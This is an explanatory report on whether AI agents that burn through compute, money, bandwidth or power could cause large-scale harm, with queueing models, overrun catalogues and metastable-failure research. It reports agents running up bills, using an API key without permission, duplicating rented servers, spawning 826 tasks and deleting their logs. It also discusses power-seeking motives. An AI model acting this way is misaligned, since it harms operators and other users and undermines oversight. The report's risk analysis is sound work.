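# Could reckless resource exhaustion by AI agents cause large-scale harm?

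## What is reckless resource exhaustion, and what would count as large-scale harm?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents write and run code, search the web, rent servers and place orders, and every step uses limited resources such as computing power, electricity, network bandwidth or money. Sometimes an agent uses far more of a resource than its task needs. Resource exhaustion occurs when it uses so much that other users, or the agent itself, can no longer get what they need. Runaway programs have caused this problem since the early days of computing, but it is uncertain whether large numbers of agents that overconsume without seeking power could cause failures that hurt whole sectors or societies, or whether such failures would stay small and easy to correct.

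### Agents and the resources they use

Researchers have no settled definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading developers emphasize different properties, with OpenAI focusing on independence from the user and Anthropic on the model's control over its own process and tools. The most useful account for studying consumption comes from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They identify an agent by its loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The loop lets an agent recover from mistakes, but it also puts no limit on what the agent consumes. After a failed step the agent tries again, and it stops only when the model outputs that the task is finished or something outside the loop intervenes.

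The resource that agents use most directly is computing power, commonly measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on defending agents against resource-exhaustion attacks, counts the tokens in every model call, including the extra calls an agent makes to recover from an error. It sets separate limits on the number of tool calls, their running time and the size of their output. The size limit matters because a tool's output goes into the model's next input and adds to the token count. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, describes how response times rise sharply and memory fills on the GPUs, the chips that run the models, when shared machines run out of capacity. Its examples are mostly deliberate attacks with crafted queries, but a large enough volume of legitimate work fills the same memory.

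Excess demand for electricity can't wait in a queue, because generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. If demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and operators cut off some customers to keep the rest connected. Inside a single data centre, running out of power may only trip a breaker or trigger a power cap that slows the chips.

A network link can carry only a limited number of bits per second. Routers, the devices that direct traffic, hold excess data in memory. When that memory is full, they discard whatever else arrives, and the senders transmit the discarded data again.

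Financial capacity can mean the operator's budget or credit. Once an agent has spent it, suppliers refuse the agent's orders. It can also mean a market's liquidity, the supply of buyers and sellers willing to trade near the current price. When liquidity runs short, even a modest order moves the price a long way. The standard example is the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour.

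### Recklessness and power-seeking

A reckless agent pursues its task while disregarding unintended costs and risks to others. The word describes a pattern of behaviour and implies no state of mind. Reid and colleagues use "planning" in the same way, for output that readers would associate with planning if a person had produced it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents misbehaving, describes a small example in which the researchers accidentally set up two agents that kept replying to each other's messages until the owner panicked and took one down.

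Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence for use beyond the present task. Suppose an agent has to finish an analysis by morning and rents fifty servers when five would do. If it releases them when the analysis is done, it has been wasteful, and also reckless if its load slowed other people's work. If it keeps them because they may be useful for some later purpose, it has begun to seek power. The bill alone will not always be enough to tell which of these happened. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* readily started background processes with no end condition in response to routine requests, and the invoice for a process that nobody remembered to stop looks much like the invoice for one that an agent chose to keep.

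*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the fullest account of the contrast. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, and worries about AI systems that actively try to gain and keep it in ways their designers did not intend. In one of his examples, an AI system runs the electricity grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. Town B may suffer badly, but the system has not sought power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to improve its calculations or resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

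Carlsmith defines power-seeking a little more broadly than the definition above. He would count the hacking as power-seeking even if the system needed the extra computers for only a single storm. Under the narrower definition, an agent that takes computers for one night and gives them up in the morning is reckless rather than power-seeking, however improper its methods.

Carlsmith argues that when an AI system does not seek power, the power it already has limits the damage it can do. He compares ordinary technological failure to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it became existential, meaning that it destroyed humanity's long-term potential. A blackout could kill thousands of people without coming close to that, so his argument does not settle whether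 reckless agents could cause smaller disasters.

An agent could also move from one category to the other. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses systems whose main motive is to score well in training and evaluation. Such aims are often short-term and take few resources to satisfy. According to the essay, developers will probably notice the resulting misbehaviour, at least at first. But it also warns that these motives may be unstable, so an agent with a modest aim could acquire a more ambitious one during deployment.

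### How an ordinary goal can absorb unlimited resources

The idea that an AI with a harmless goal might consume resources without limit predates today's agents. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that persist unless something explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. His usual example, which he also gave in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess robot. More space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, including chess, and a robot whose goal mentions only chess gives no weight to the people who lose those resources.

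In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a drive for efficiency alongside the drive for resources. His robot would hoard resources but waste very little energy or storage. A runaway agent does roughly the reverse, so his argument, even if sound, predicts a different failure.

Bostrom (2012) comes closer in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check again and again that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each further test adds less than the one before, but the agent will keep testing as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it values and no other action looks better.

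In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named the wider problem infrastructure profusion, in which an AI system builds a vast apparatus to pursue a simple goal. John Danaher's summary of the argument for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, includes the case of a system that converts the solar system into computing material to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Danaher also discusses an obvious remedy, asking for a limited quantity instead of a maximum. Bostrom replies that a rational agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having miscounted, so it always has a reason to continue. Asking only for a 95% chance of success does not reassure him either, because nothing guarantees that the agent would reach 95% by a method people would recognise as sensible.

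Other writers doubt that the argument applies so widely. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, notes that an agent has less reason to build up infrastructure if it has a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to fulfil. It also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that being clever is not the same as wanting to dominate anyone. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the premise, shared by Bostrom and Carlsmith, that power is a useful intermediate goal for agents with very different final aims.

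Reckless exhaustion does not depend on who is right in that dispute. The relevant part of Bostrom's example is its condition that the agent keeps checking as long as it loses nothing by doing so. An agent comes close to meeting that condition when its operator pays the bill and its instructions never mention the bill, even if the agent is not superintelligent and makes no plans for the next day.

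### Capacity, headroom and waiting

Whether an agent's waste hurts anyone else depends heavily on how busy the system already is. A system's capacity is the most it can serve at once, and its headroom is the capacity not in use. A simple queue shows why headroom matters.

Take one server that handles requests one at a time. Requests arrive at random, on average λ of them per second, and each takes s seconds on average to serve, with durations that also vary at random (an exponential distribution, in the textbook version). The utilisation ρ, the share of capacity in use, is λ × s. A new request finds on average L others ahead of it, counting the one in service. It waits for all of them and then for its own turn, so its average total time is

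W = s × (L + 1).

The number of requests present equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays, a result known as Little's law: L = λ × W. Putting the second equation into the first gives W = ρW + s, and therefore

W = s / (1 − ρ).

If serving a request takes one second, the average time from arrival to completion is 2 seconds at 50% utilisation, 5 seconds at 80%, 20 seconds at 95% and 100 seconds at 99%. Less than a fifth more traffic raises utilisation from 80% to 95% and quadruples the delay. Adding the same amount of traffic to a server at 30% utilisation would lengthen the delay from about 1.4 seconds to 1.8, which few users would notice. At 100%, the formula gives no finite delay, because the queue keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts.

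In a real service with many servers behind one queue, delays stay low until the system is nearly full and then climb more abruptly than in this model. The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, but agents that react to the same event can send their requests together. Power grids and markets do not follow this curve, although they too are most fragile when their reserves are low.

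### Four levels of harm

Resource exhaustion can harm very different groups of people, and much confusion comes from treating a large bill and a regional blackout as evidence for the same claim.

| Level | Who bears the harm | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or company running the agent | An unexpected bill, or a task that never finishes |
| Service | Other users of one system | A website or model provider slows down or refuses requests |
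| Sector | Many organisations in one industry | Banks or hospitals lose a supplier they have in common |
| Society | The public, across several sectors | Power, payments or emergency care fail over a wide area |

Large-scale harm here means many deaths, the loss of essential services to millions of people for days, or a comparably serious economic loss. The first two levels fall short of this almost by definition. Whether a sector-level failure qualifies depends on what the sector provides and how long the failure lasts. Losing a popular chatbot for an afternoon does not count, however many people use it, but losing hospital systems across a country for several days probably would. For comparison, Carlsmith's example of "high-impact" harm from power-seeking AI is more than a trillion dollars of damage.

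Who can intervene also depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish three: deployments where one organisation governs every agent, deployments where several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments such as the public internet, where no central authority exists. A company can switch off its own agents, but Reid and colleagues argue that in open environments some failures appear only across the whole population of agents, where no single organisation's controls can address them.

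### Two positions

On one view, small overloads can combine and spread. Agents that share a model, a design or a trigger produce correlated demand, which rises in many places at once and uses up capacity that looked ample on an average day. In a cascading failure, one service fails and its users move to the alternatives, overloading those in turn. Some overloads, called metastable failures, sustain themselves after their original cause has gone. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional cascade in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a major internet provider, and companies' agents automatically rent servers at other cloud firms. Agents there mistake the rush for a cyberattack and restrict access. Companies fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the utilities impose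 rolling blackouts. Driverless cars stop in the road and block ambulances, while trading agents throw the stock market into chaos. Hundreds of people die. The essay uses this scenario to argue that a cascade could come from agents that each do exactly what they are meant to do, which would leave no single faulty machine to find and switch off.

The other view is that such overloads stay local, visible and easy to correct. An agent can consume only what someone's machines, wires or credit will supply, and suppliers have good reason to set limits. A quota caps how much a user may consume in total, a rate limit caps how fast, and a circuit breaker automatically halts activity that crosses a threshold. Overconsumption causes slow responses and rising bills, so the detection lag, the time before someone able to stop it notices, should be short. A reckless agent also has no reason to resist being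 stopped. It does not secretly copy itself or fight its operator for control, so an ordinary administrative action can stop it. Banks, hospitals and power companies also keep reserves and fallback procedures, and an overload would have to overcome many of these at once, for days, to meet the definition of large-scale harm.

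## How much damage does a single runaway agent do?

Bills traced to a single runaway agent range from a couple of dollars to an estimated $78,000, and nearly all went to the person or company running the agent. An agent can run up such a bill through ordinary behaviour because several of the causes multiply one another's effects.

### How one agent comes to overconsume

Each time an agent retries a failed step, its operator pays again. In *An Expensive Little Snafu*, the blogger artlu describes asking an agent to take in one large text file. The call to the model never succeeded, so artlu tried another approach, but the software running the agent kept finding the failed file and retrying in the background. Each day, the retries used up a daily allowance of credits in about half an hour, then switched to a more expensive pay-as-you-go supplier for the rest of the day. Over about a week, this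 cost a couple of hundred dollars. When many clients retry against one struggling service, they can overload it further, which is called a retry storm, but a single agent doing this mostly harms its owner.

Some loops involve no visible error. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project before he left for two weeks in Europe. The agent reviewed the same data repeatedly, and OpenAI charged his card $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days. He came home to a bill of just under $500.

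Long tasks also become more expensive with every step. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it sends the history of the task, called the context, each time. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. Over n steps the total is

2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2,

which comes to 10.1 million tokens for 100 steps and 40.2 million for 200. Twice as many steps cost about four times as much. *The 272K Tripwire* (2026), a guide to Codex's pricing, gives the July 2026 price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million input tokens, so the 100-step task would cost about $50 in input alone. Text that the model has recently processed costs only a tenth as much, which could bring the bill down to about $6. However, a single request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs double the usual input rate,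 and a 200-step task would cross that line about two-thirds of the way through.

Rereading old context can make up nearly all of an agent's token use. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex user reported that 97.9% of about 9.31 billion tokens of traffic was old context going through the model again. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* draws on a small software firm's own records, in which 52 of 3,808 Codex sessions used half of all the input tokens. Those sessions ran in a mode that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, so an agent that was only waiting kept checking whether the wait was over, and each check meant rereading hundreds of thousands of tokens.

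Many agents can start sub-agents, each with its own loop and context, which multiplies token use. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is good at choosing when to start sub-agents and how many to start, but that developers can restrict them to cases where the extra tokens would improve the result. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (2026), a commentary on Codex, estimates that a standard session uses 50,000 to 150,000 tokens and a session with four sub-agents uses 300,000 to 900,000.

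The numbers grow much faster if sub-agents can delegate too. If each agent delegates to b others, down to d levels below the first, the total number of agents is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

If each agent starts three sub-agents, a tree with six levels below the first agent contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 agents, two-thirds of them on the bottom level. A limit of two levels reduces the total to 13. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* puts the cost of a standard session at between $0.25 and $4.50. If every agent ran one such session, the full tree would cost between about $270 and $4,900, and the shallow one between about $3 and $59. Each agent in the larger tree delegates three tasks, which might look sensible to anyone who saw only that agent.

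An agent with access to a cloud account can rent machines as well as buy tokens. If it repeats a setup step because it is unsure whether the step worked, it may leave a second set of machines running. Those machines cost money by the hour until somebody deletes them, even if the agent has stopped.

An agent that runs out of one resource can switch to another. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), another forum user describes splitting an image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions. One reached the limit of the user's subscription, then wrote scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's metered service, using a key from a file in its working folder. It made 1,917 requests in a day, which cost roughly $453. The user had not meant it to use that key, but it did so only for the task at hand, so it was reckless rather than power-seeking.

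### Khan's catalogue of overruns

We can learn little from single incidents about which of these causes matter most. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected a larger set from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code and public problem reports. Khan selected 21 agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either offered some cost or token limit or had a problem report about overspending. Khan then searched their reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates, and kept 110.

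Only 63 of the 110 are confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged a gap in their cost controls. Of the rest, 14 are requests for controls that did not exist, and 5 are borderline. A second person classified the entries independently and agreed closely with Khan on their types.

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by mechanism. Retry loops were the most common, with 27 entries. In another 22, operators could not properly see what they were spending. Growing context accounted for 13 and delegation for 11, and in 12 more the software had no working budget control. These counts include entries beyond the 63 confirmed incidents, and the two raters agreed only moderately on the mechanisms. A single overrun also often fits more than one category, as when a retry loop adds every failed attempt to the context.

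One easily missed fault in the delegation entries occurs when several sub-agents share a budget. Each checks that enough money remains, and all of them spend before any of the spending registers. Khan reproduced this in a small experiment, in which a version without proper bookkeeping exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while three versions with it never did.

The losses in the catalogue are small. The largest, about $2,150 from a single user, makes up most of the recorded total. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lost $235 in four days. Developers often fixed the faults quickly, in several cases on the day they were reported. Khan found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before a user paid for it, but a collection of complaints would be unlikely to include one, because people rarely complain about losses that never happened.

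The catalogue also can't be used to estimate how common overruns are. Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported such problems, then searched them for more, and did not count the agent runs that went well. The count of 63 therefore can't give a meaningful rate, and Khan claims only that the same failures recur across independent projects. The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects grew as well. Khan also checked a separate group of 20 popular projects, chosen without the cost keywords, and found possible overruns or missing controls in 12 of them. This makes it less likely that the search terms alone created the pattern, but it doesn't provide a rate per agent or per task.

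The $2,150 maximum is also uncertain and may be too low, because Khan could see only public reports about open-source software, and a company that loses a large sum has little reason to describe it there.

Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) tries to measure the frequency of overruns directly by surveying managers responsible for technology spending in the United States, Britain and India. It found that 97% of organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and that 36% had seen one materially affect their budget or operations. Cognizant is a consultancy with an interest in selling help with such problems, and "beyond expected" could describe a $3 task that cost $6. The 36% figure is more informative, although managers may differ widely on what counts as material. At most, the survey suggests that small overruns are routine in large companies.

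### The DN42 scan

On 9 May 2026 an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request to DN42, a hobby network whose members link their machines to practise running the technology behind the internet's main routes. The message, reproduced in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), came from a self-described friendly AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network. The agent's instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to handle the registration. It set a deadline of the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire. A member told it to read the registration guide and closed the request. The agent later submitted a formal application.

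Indexing a network means scanning it, or sending messages to many addresses to see which ones answer. DN42's members mostly accept scans if the person responsible announces them, lets others opt out and keeps to a reasonable rate. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent prepared for a much bigger scan, at 20 gigabits per second, that could continue if some of its machines failed. It rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, along with supporting services. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated all of these servers and services. DN42's members estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

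Many of those members run their part of the network on small rented servers. A scan at the planned speed could have overwhelmed those servers, which would have shifted the harm from the operator to other users of a service.

Instead, according to Lan Tian, the members fed the agent false information, tried to run up its charges for outgoing traffic and directed it to a tarpit, a site full of junk text made to waste an AI system's time. They also had it work out how long it would take to scan a block of 2^120 addresses, which is too many to scan with any amount of bandwidth. Some of the final bill may therefore have come from their efforts rather than the agent's own waste, and there is no way to tell how much.

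After about 24 hours, the operator noticed a $6,531.30 charge on a payment card and shut the agent down. The charge was the first warning because AWS's billing data can lag spending by up to a day. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator concluded that the next attempt would need a better agent. DN42 adopted a rule that only real people may take part.

Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, points out that outsiders cannot easily check the original request or the operator's email about the bill. The case rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. Even so, it is unusually detailed, and it shows several causes combining in one agent. The agent chose far too large a design and built it more than once, and nothing stopped it for a day.

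A runaway process can also last much longer and cost almost nothing. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Even if all of those tokens were billed at GPT-5.6 Sol's output price of $30 per million, they would cost $1.80. Another agent in the study kept replying to emails it had already answered because its instruction to check the inbox and respond had no stopping condition. The damage depends much less on how long a loop lasts than on how much each turn costs and how quickly the turns follow one another.

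### Larger losses

The best-supported large loss from a single agent is about $50,000. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes the case from a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds that the agent was correcting discrepancies in a ledger for a global financial-services company when it encountered a corrupted empty value. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction.

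The company could presumably afford the $50,000 bill, but the agent's loop also disrupted live business transactions. That makes this case more relevant to large-scale harm than some that cost more.

The evidence for a possible larger loss is weaker. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that on 10 July 2026 a Codex user asked the agent to check one product module's user interface. The agent created 826 further tasks, switched to a more capable model and began working on servers, login systems, audits and a software release. By Cross's account, the user had set no spending limit. The $78,000 is an estimate of what the tokens would cost, and because the agent deleted most of its logs, nobody can fully reconstruct what happened. Token counts on a user's own machine can also mislead. The forum user with 9.31 billion tokens first said they were all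 billed tokens, then retracted this after finding that nearly all of them came from rereading, which is cheap.

Losses above $100,000 come from whole projects or from theft. Jacobs's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* summarises a Financial Times report on Amazon's internal discussions. The $1.8 million project used Anthropic's Claude to match author information with product listings, and the overspending went unnoticed for five months. A financial auditing tool ran up $541,000 in unexpected costs, and a delivery project another $134,000. These were AI systems with poor cost control, and Jacobs does not attribute any of the spending to a single agent. Amazon objected that critics were picking out small, isolated examples. The amounts were small for a company of its size, since $1.8 million is about a thousandth of one percent of its quarterly revenue.

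Thefts of AI access are better evidence of how fast one account can lose money. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who used a company's stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. The thieves were reselling access, so they had an incentive to use as much as they could. A reckless agent with the same keys and enough sub-agents could in principle spend as quickly, but there is no documented case of this.

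| Case | Loss | Duration | Average loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message loop in *Agents of Chaos* | Under $2 | At least nine days | Under 1 cent |
| DN42 scan | $6,531, later $1,894 | About 24 hours | About $270 before the reduction |
| Amazon's product-matching project | $1.8 million | Five months | About $500 |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under an hour | Over $50,000 |
| Theft of a company's AI access | Nearly $1 million | Under eight hours | About $125,000 |

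A large bill is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that some OpenAI researchers use more than that amount every day on work the company wants done, which is more than the whole DN42 bill. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a three-person team whose roughly 100 coding agents used that much in a month. OpenAI, which employs the team's leader, paid for it.

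### Adding up the losses

No single agent has come near causing large-scale harm. A loss of $1 billion in one day would require about 153,000 incidents the size of DN42, at $6,531 each. If AWS reduced every bill as it did DN42's, the number would rise to about 528,000. It would take 20,000 incidents the size of the accounting agent's. A loss of a trillion dollars, Carlsmith's example of high-impact harm, would require a thousand times as many incidents in each case.

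A sudden jump to 153,000 runaway agents in a day would need a common cause. Suppose that 1,000 agents a day ran up bills like DN42's, each for an unrelated reason. The daily count would typically vary by only about 32 in either direction (the square root of 1,000), and even 1,200 would be extraordinary. The losses would come to about $6.5 million a day, a steady cost that companies could plan for.

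Bills also overstate what society loses. Most of the $6,531 would have gone from the operator to Amazon, and Amazon gave up more than two-thirds of it. The real loss was the electricity and whatever other customers could have done with the servers. A bill can understate the harm too, as it did for the company whose transactions the accounting agent disrupted. Bills also change with token prices. ITPro cites an index on which a million tokens cost over $2 in June 2026 and 99 cents by early September, so an agent wasting the same number of tokens in September would have run up about half the bill while using about as much machine time.

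The comparison looks different when it counts servers instead of money. Even without the duplicates, 153,000 copies of the DN42 agent would request 765,000 large servers with nearly 37 million virtual processors. Probably no cloud company keeps that many idle. Once it ran out, the company would have to refuse further requests. The agents' bills would then stop growing, but a hospital or a bank that needed extra servers that afternoon would be refused too. Adding up the agents' bills misses this kind of loss, which arises only when agents compete with one another, and with everyone else, for the same capacity.

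## How can an overload outlast its cause and spread?

A metastable failure is an overload that continues long after its original cause has gone, because the system's response to the overload creates enough extra work to keep it overloaded. An ordinary shortage of servers, by contrast, ends when the agents that caused it stop requesting them. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term "metastable failure" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), after reviewing a decade of experience with very large computer systems.

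### A trigger and a loop

A metastable failure begins with a trigger, a temporary event that pushes demand above capacity. It might be a burst of requests, a power loss or a faulty software update. A feedback loop then turns the resulting delays into more work.

*Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) describes a common way for an overload to outlast its cause. A short burst of requests leaves a backlog in a server's queue, and every new request has to wait behind it. If the wait exceeds a fixed limit, the timeout, the program that sent the request (the client) gives up and may send it again. The server still processes the abandoned request when its turn comes, although nobody is waiting for the answer. The server is working at full speed, so its throughput is high, but its goodput, the work that somebody can use, is close to zero.

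Ending the burst does not stop the overload, because retries now cause the excess load. Bronson and colleagues therefore regard the retry loop as the root cause. If engineers fix only the faulty update that triggered it, a failed disk or a busy afternoon can start the same loop later.

### When retries can keep a service stuck

Suppose a service can process μ requests per second, users send λ new ones per second, and clients retry each failed request up to r times. On a normal day almost nothing fails, and the load is λ. When delays are so long that every attempt fails, clients send each request 1 + r times, and the load rises to

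λ(1 + r).

If that exceeds μ, the queue can't shrink, so the delays continue and the attempts keep failing. A service can therefore get stuck under a level of demand that it normally handles whenever

μ / (1 + r) < λ < μ.

Suppose a service can handle 300 requests per second and normally receives 280, and its clients wait two seconds for an answer and retry once. If the service stops for five seconds, at least 1,400 requests pile up. When it restarts, it can handle 20 more requests per second than normal demand, which would clear the backlog in 70 seconds if nobody retried. But each new request has more than four seconds of work ahead of it, so it times out and its client sends it again. The load climbs towards 560 requests per second, and the backlog grows by up to 260 requests per second.

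Recovery would be certain only if demand fell below 150 requests per second, about half its usual level. With five retries, the load could reach 1,680 requests per second, and demand would have to fall below 50. A service with such clients could stay overloaded even if it normally ran at less than a fifth of its capacity. This cannot happen without retries, because a simple queue with demand below capacity always clears its backlog in a time roughly proportional to the backlog's length.

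Companies keep retries despite this risk because they work well on most days. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, points out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that watches only that number will think it has improved the service. Caches, which store the answers to common requests, create a similar temptation. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 per second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) argues that avoiding this vulnerable condition is sometimes impossible and otherwise expensive.

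### What simulations add to the formula

A service within the formula's range can get stuck, but whether it does also depends on its queue and timeouts. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server with a capacity of 10 requests per second, normal demand of 9.5, a nine-second timeout and three retries. They raised demand to 20 for 200 seconds. The queue still had not emptied ten minutes after demand returned to normal.

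The server recovered quickly when demand was held to 8 after the burst, although under the formula recovery was certain only if demand fell below 2.5. This was probably because the queue held at most 100 requests, or about ten seconds of work. Even when the queue was full, the wait was only slightly longer than the timeout, so a modest cut in demand brought the wait for many requests back under the timeout.

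In a related simulation, the length of the queue determined whether a server recovered from a surge in demand. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, modeled a server running at half its capacity, with demand of 5 requests per second, a five-second timeout and five retries. They then raised demand to 15 requests per second for ten minutes. The server recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it had still not recovered half an hour after the surge. A queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds to process, so most requests that enter it get an answer in time, whereas a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, by which time the requests have timed out.

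The researchers also reproduced the stuck state on real cloud machines running a dummy service. Retries made up a 20% larger share of the traffic there than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet explained the difference.

### Two accounts of the cause

Alvaro and colleagues define metastability by how long a system takes to move between its good and bad states. They use a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the present state. In the single-server version, the state is the number of requests at the server and the number of failed requests waiting to be retried. From most starting points, the model moves quickly towards a nearly empty queue or a full one and stays there for a very long time. The researchers proved that even a full queue eventually drains, so a system is "stuck" only in the sense that recovery takes much longer than the brief event that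 caused the overload.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, look for the cause in the system's design. They distinguish a metastable fault, a weakness in how the parts fit together, from a metastable failure, the breakdown that may result. A fault exists when the parts form a loop in which each part's recovery can disturb the next. In a retry storm, clients resend unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server handles requests in order of arrival and spends its time on duplicates, so the clients still get no answers.

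On this account, a system can keep a fault from becoming a failure by doing the helpful work first. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the retry storm in their model would be prevented if the server handled new requests before retries, or if clients used exponential backoff, waiting longer after every failed attempt. They consider the usual remedy of turning requests away inferior because they trace the failure to when clients retry and which requests the server handles first, which are both matters of scheduling.

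They also object to defining metastable failure as self-sustaining overload, because some cases don't fit that definition. At a large gaming platform, a management program watched for regular signals from its servers, put any silent one to sleep and woke a replacement. After several servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send their signals. The program put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to start and were also overloaded by the time they were running. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones were available again.

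Another criticism is that Markov chains leave out a system's history, such as the order in which requests are waiting. Alvaro and colleagues partly compensate by adjusting their model to match detailed simulations. Their method also predicts recovery times, whereas the fault account is better for finding harmful interactions that nobody thought to represent as a queue. Agents may produce many such interactions, because they react to errors in ways their designers did not specify.

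### How failure reaches other services

A failure can spread to a service that depends on the one that failed. Alvaro and colleagues modelled a server with 32 workers, each of which had to wait for an answer from a second server before taking another request. When the second server slowed down, all 32 could end up waiting, leaving the first server unable to serve anyone although nothing was wrong with it. Normal demand was only 0.5 requests per second, and the second server could process 2.8. Yet the model's settling time, which the researchers use as a stand-in for recovery time, was about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. Such a long delay suggests that a system like this could need outside intervention to recover.

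Failure can also spread to a service that takes over a failed one's work. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a group of servers that handles 1,000 requests per second until a second group fails and its traffic moves to the first. The first group then receives 1,200 requests per second, more than it can handle. Its servers crash or miss deadlines, and it completes far fewer than 1,000.

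The danger depends on how many substitutes there are and how busy they were. If n equal services each run at utilisation ρ and one fails, the others share its load and run at

ρ × n / (n − 1).

If three services share a load and each runs at 70% of capacity, the failure of one would require the other two to run at 105%. If one of those then failed, the last would need to run at 210%. With ten services at 70%, one failure would raise the other nine to 78%, which they could probably handle. Some blackouts spread in a similar way, when a failed power line's current shifts to lines that are already near their limits.

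Markets are rarely split so evenly. Suppose the leading provider has 80% of the traffic and a small rival has 5%. If the leader fails and just a tenth of its traffic moves to the rival, the rival's load rises from 5% to 13% of all traffic, more than two and a half times its usual level. Switching helps the failed service if clients stop retrying there. Overflow is most harmful when clients send requests to the rival and also keep retrying the failed service.

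### The congestion collapse of 1986

The internet suffered a retry storm in October 1986, when it was still a research network. Computers sent data in packets and resent any packet that the receiving computer did not confirm in time. As queues grew in the routers, confirmations arrived late, and senders transmitted copies of packets that were still on their way. These duplicates took up much of the network's capacity. The data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

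In 1988, Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, published a remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* that changed how senders behaved without adding network capacity. A sender begins with one packet in transit and roughly doubles the number with each round trip until a packet goes missing. It treats the loss as a sign of congestion and sets a target of half the number it had in transit. It then builds up again, adding only about one packet per round trip once it nears that target. The sender also measures how much delays vary, which makes it less likely to mistake a slow confirmation for a lost packet, and it doubles its waiting time after each failed attempt. Later versions of these rules still control much of the internet's traffic.

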